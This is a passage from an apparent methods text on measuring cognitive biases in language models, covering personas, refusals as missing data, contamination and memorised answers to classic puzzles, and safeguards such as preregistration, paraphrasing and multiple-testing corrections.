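A persona can determine a result by itself. If a prompt describes a cautious investor and the model turns down every gamble, the model is following the prompt, so the experiment has measured the persona instead of a bias. Even a single sentence can shift the score a little, as the "rational investor" instruction did in Bini and colleagues' experiments.

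Descriptions that give only facts such as age and income do not reliably make a simulation more accurate, though they seem safer. In Cummins's first experiment, detailed descriptions somewhat improved the ranking of the simulated people. Cummins also split the human sample in half repeatedly and checked whether each configuration came closer to one half than the other half did. A small GPT-5 model given no information about the people it was simulating did so most often, in 89% of the splits.

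Some experiments do not work when repeated draws from one model stand in for a group of participants. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. To measure it, a researcher compares each person's estimate with the actual share of participants who agree. Suppose a model prefers option A on all of 100 draws and estimates each time that 70% of people would agree. The share of draws that agree is 100%, so the model appears to underestimate agreement by 30 points. This apparent reversal of the bias occurs only because all the draws came from one model. The researcher needs to compare the model's estimate with the opinions of real people instead.

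Refusals cause a different problem because they can be more common in one condition than in another. The table shows invented results for 100 draws of each wording of the disease problem.

| | Certain programme | Gamble | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Deaths | 42 | 28 | 30 |

If the researcher drops the refusals, 60% of the remaining answers favour the certain programme under both wordings, and the model seems to have no framing effect. But if all 30 refusals would otherwise have been gambles, the effect is 18 points in the human direction. If they would all have been choices of the certain programme, it is 12 points in the opposite direction. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting zero. The difference in refusals between the wordings is also a framing effect.

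How a study handles missing answers can also change its conclusion. In Cummins's second experiment, 13 of the 66 configurations were unusable, mainly because models refused to guess a person's gender, age or race. Some of the other 53 had few complete sets of answers, and one had only six. When Cummins left out the questions on gender, age and race, all 66 configurations became usable, and the lowest score fell from 0.23 to 0.01.

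### When the model has already seen the test

Contamination, the presence of a test or its answer in a model's training data, can raise or lower the measured bias. A textbook account of the Linda problem usually gives both the mistake most people make and the reason it is a mistake. A model that has learned from such accounts may recite the correct answer and appear unbiased, or it may repeat the famous mistake, especially if the prompt asks it to answer as a participant or names the experiment.

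Changing the names in a problem is the simplest way to look for memorised answers. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, describe a case in which GPT-4 solved a new problem when the prompt included the Linda problem as a worked example, but failed when the example was about someone called Bob. They also changed a well-known puzzle about racing 25 horses into one about bunnies, and GPT-4 and Claude did significantly worse.

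To decide whether such a drop is more than chance, Jiang and colleagues compare the original and altered versions of each problem in pairs. Only the pairs with different outcomes count:

z = (b − a) / √(a + b)

Here a is the number of pairs in which the model solved only the original, and b is the number in which it solved only the altered version. If a is 25 and b is 5, z is −3.7, a value that would rarely occur by chance.

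One of their alterations tests whether a model relies on resemblance, rather than on memory. In a problem about Kai, a community leader who cares about his cultural heritage, the longer option says that he is a law enforcement worker and takes part in cultural preservation organisations. The altered version replaces the organisations with learning to play the ukulele. This removes the detail that makes the longer option tempting, so people would probably make fewer mistakes too. A model that improved would be relying on resemblance, which is the human bias.

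A more thorough approach is to write a new story around the same structure. Avena and colleagues did this with classic probability puzzles. Models scored almost perfectly on nearly all the familiar versions, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised ones. The drop was largest for models without a chain of thought. Some stronger models still recognised the original puzzle, so the drop may understate how much they relied on memory. But it could also overstate this, because the disguised puzzles may be harder to follow. Giving both versions to people would show whether the versions are equally difficult.

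The most revealing of these puzzles resembles the Monty Hall problem but has the opposite answer. Three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. After the contestant picks a door, the host, who cannot tell the sheep apart, opens one of the other doors that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do. The sheep revealed is the ordinary one. If the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host had only a half chance of doing so. The valuable sheep is therefore twice as likely to be behind the contestant's door as behind the other closed door, so the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch", as in the classic problem. This suggests that they relied on a memorised answer, because a story that was simply harder could cause errors of any kind.

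Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024), in *Meaningless is better*, went further by replacing revealing words with codes. They adapted Suri and colleagues' variant of the Linda problem, which describes a woman with long hair and a colourful coat reading in a café. The model has to say whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. Their two coded versions replaced "artist" with "b321" and "reading" with "rfg5a", and one also added neutral descriptions, such as "a location". The table shows how often each model answered correctly.

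| | Original story | Codes with descriptions | Codes without descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-4 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The number of correct answers rose from 0 of 80 to 13 and 14 of 40, and both increases were statistically significant. The last two totals are similar, but GPT-4 and Gemini changed in opposite directions between them. When the descriptions were removed, GPT-4 went from always right to almost always wrong, and Gemini went from always wrong to always right. Gemini also declined to choose in 19 of its 20 answers to the original story. Chadimová and colleagues counted these as wrong, so almost a quarter of the 80 wrong answers were hardly evidence of the conjunction fallacy.

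GPT-4 failed on the original café story, yet it solved the Linda problem on all 100 attempts in the experiments by Bini and colleagues. One would expect this if the model had memorised the answer about Linda but not the rule behind it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different prompts and Chadimová and colleagues reached GPT-4 through Microsoft's Copilot. The café story also explicitly describes the woman as reading, which makes the longer option unusually tempting.

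New stories made models look worse because a memorised answer no longer helped, while codes made some of them look better because they removed the stereotype that tempts people. Both changes sometimes have little effect. Changing names and numbers barely altered most scores in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's causal judgments hardly changed in Dettki and colleagues' abstract versions.

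A lower error rate after such a change doesn't by itself show that the earlier errors were memorised. If people improve just as much on the altered version, the change has made the task easier. If only the model improves, memory is a more plausible explanation. Researchers can also vary whether the prompt names the experiment. If a framing effect appears only when the prompt mentions "a study of framing", the model may be producing the response expected of a participant.

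### Safeguards and their limits

*Preregistration* means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data. Lin recommends that the plan include the unit of analysis, the number of draws and the method for handling multiple tests. Cummins would add the human data for comparison and the measure of success. Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing the configuration with the most favourable results afterwards. But the configuration they preregister may not be typical, and a study with one prompt can still get a result that no other prompt would give.

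Using many paraphrases deals with that weakness. Chandramouli and Gernand did this in their framing experiment, which also included mirrored scenarios. But researchers have to judge which wordings are equivalent. *BiAxisBias* excluded words such as "true" and "acceptable" from its paraphrases, because asking whether a statement is true is different from asking whether the model agrees with it. Paraphrases can also share a flaw. If the risky option comes second in all 50, a preference for risk can't be distinguished from a preference for the second option. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) avoids this by labelling each answer A in one version and B in the other.

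Cummins also recommends reporting the results of all the configurations, sorted by size, in a *specification curve*. Readers can then see whether an effect appears in nearly all of them or only in a few. The curve still depends on which configurations the researcher thought to include, and its median isn't necessarily correct, because the set could contain ten versions of a bad prompt and only one good one.

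Researchers who want a configuration that imitates people can choose it using half of the human data and test it on the other half. This worked in Cummins's second experiment, where the match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80 among 500 respondents. It failed with 85 people, which suggests that the method needs a large human sample. Many researchers hoped to avoid collecting such a sample by using simulations.

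Large benchmarks also need a correction for *multiple testing*. Testing 30 biases in 20 models takes 600 tests, and about 30 of them would be significant at the 5% level even if none of the effects were real. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which controls false alarms strictly but misses many real effects. Jiang and colleagues use the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% divided by the number of tests, the second with twice that, and so on. It then counts every result up to the last one within its limit as significant.

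For example, five tests might give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. Without correction, four are significant at the 0.05 level. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three remain significant. Under Bonferroni, only the first does. Neither correction helps against a systematic fault. If a model always picks the last option, the p-values will be so small that they stay significant after any correction.

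Finally, a study should name the exact version of each model and the date of the test, because providers can change a model without announcing it. Meyer and colleagues report that they ran the personality questionnaire on the proprietary models on April 15, 2026 and the risk tasks on May 27. Lin also asks researchers to archive the exact prompts and the raw answers. The date identifies which model a result describes, but once the provider withdraws that version, nobody can repeat the test and the archived answers are the only evidence left to check.
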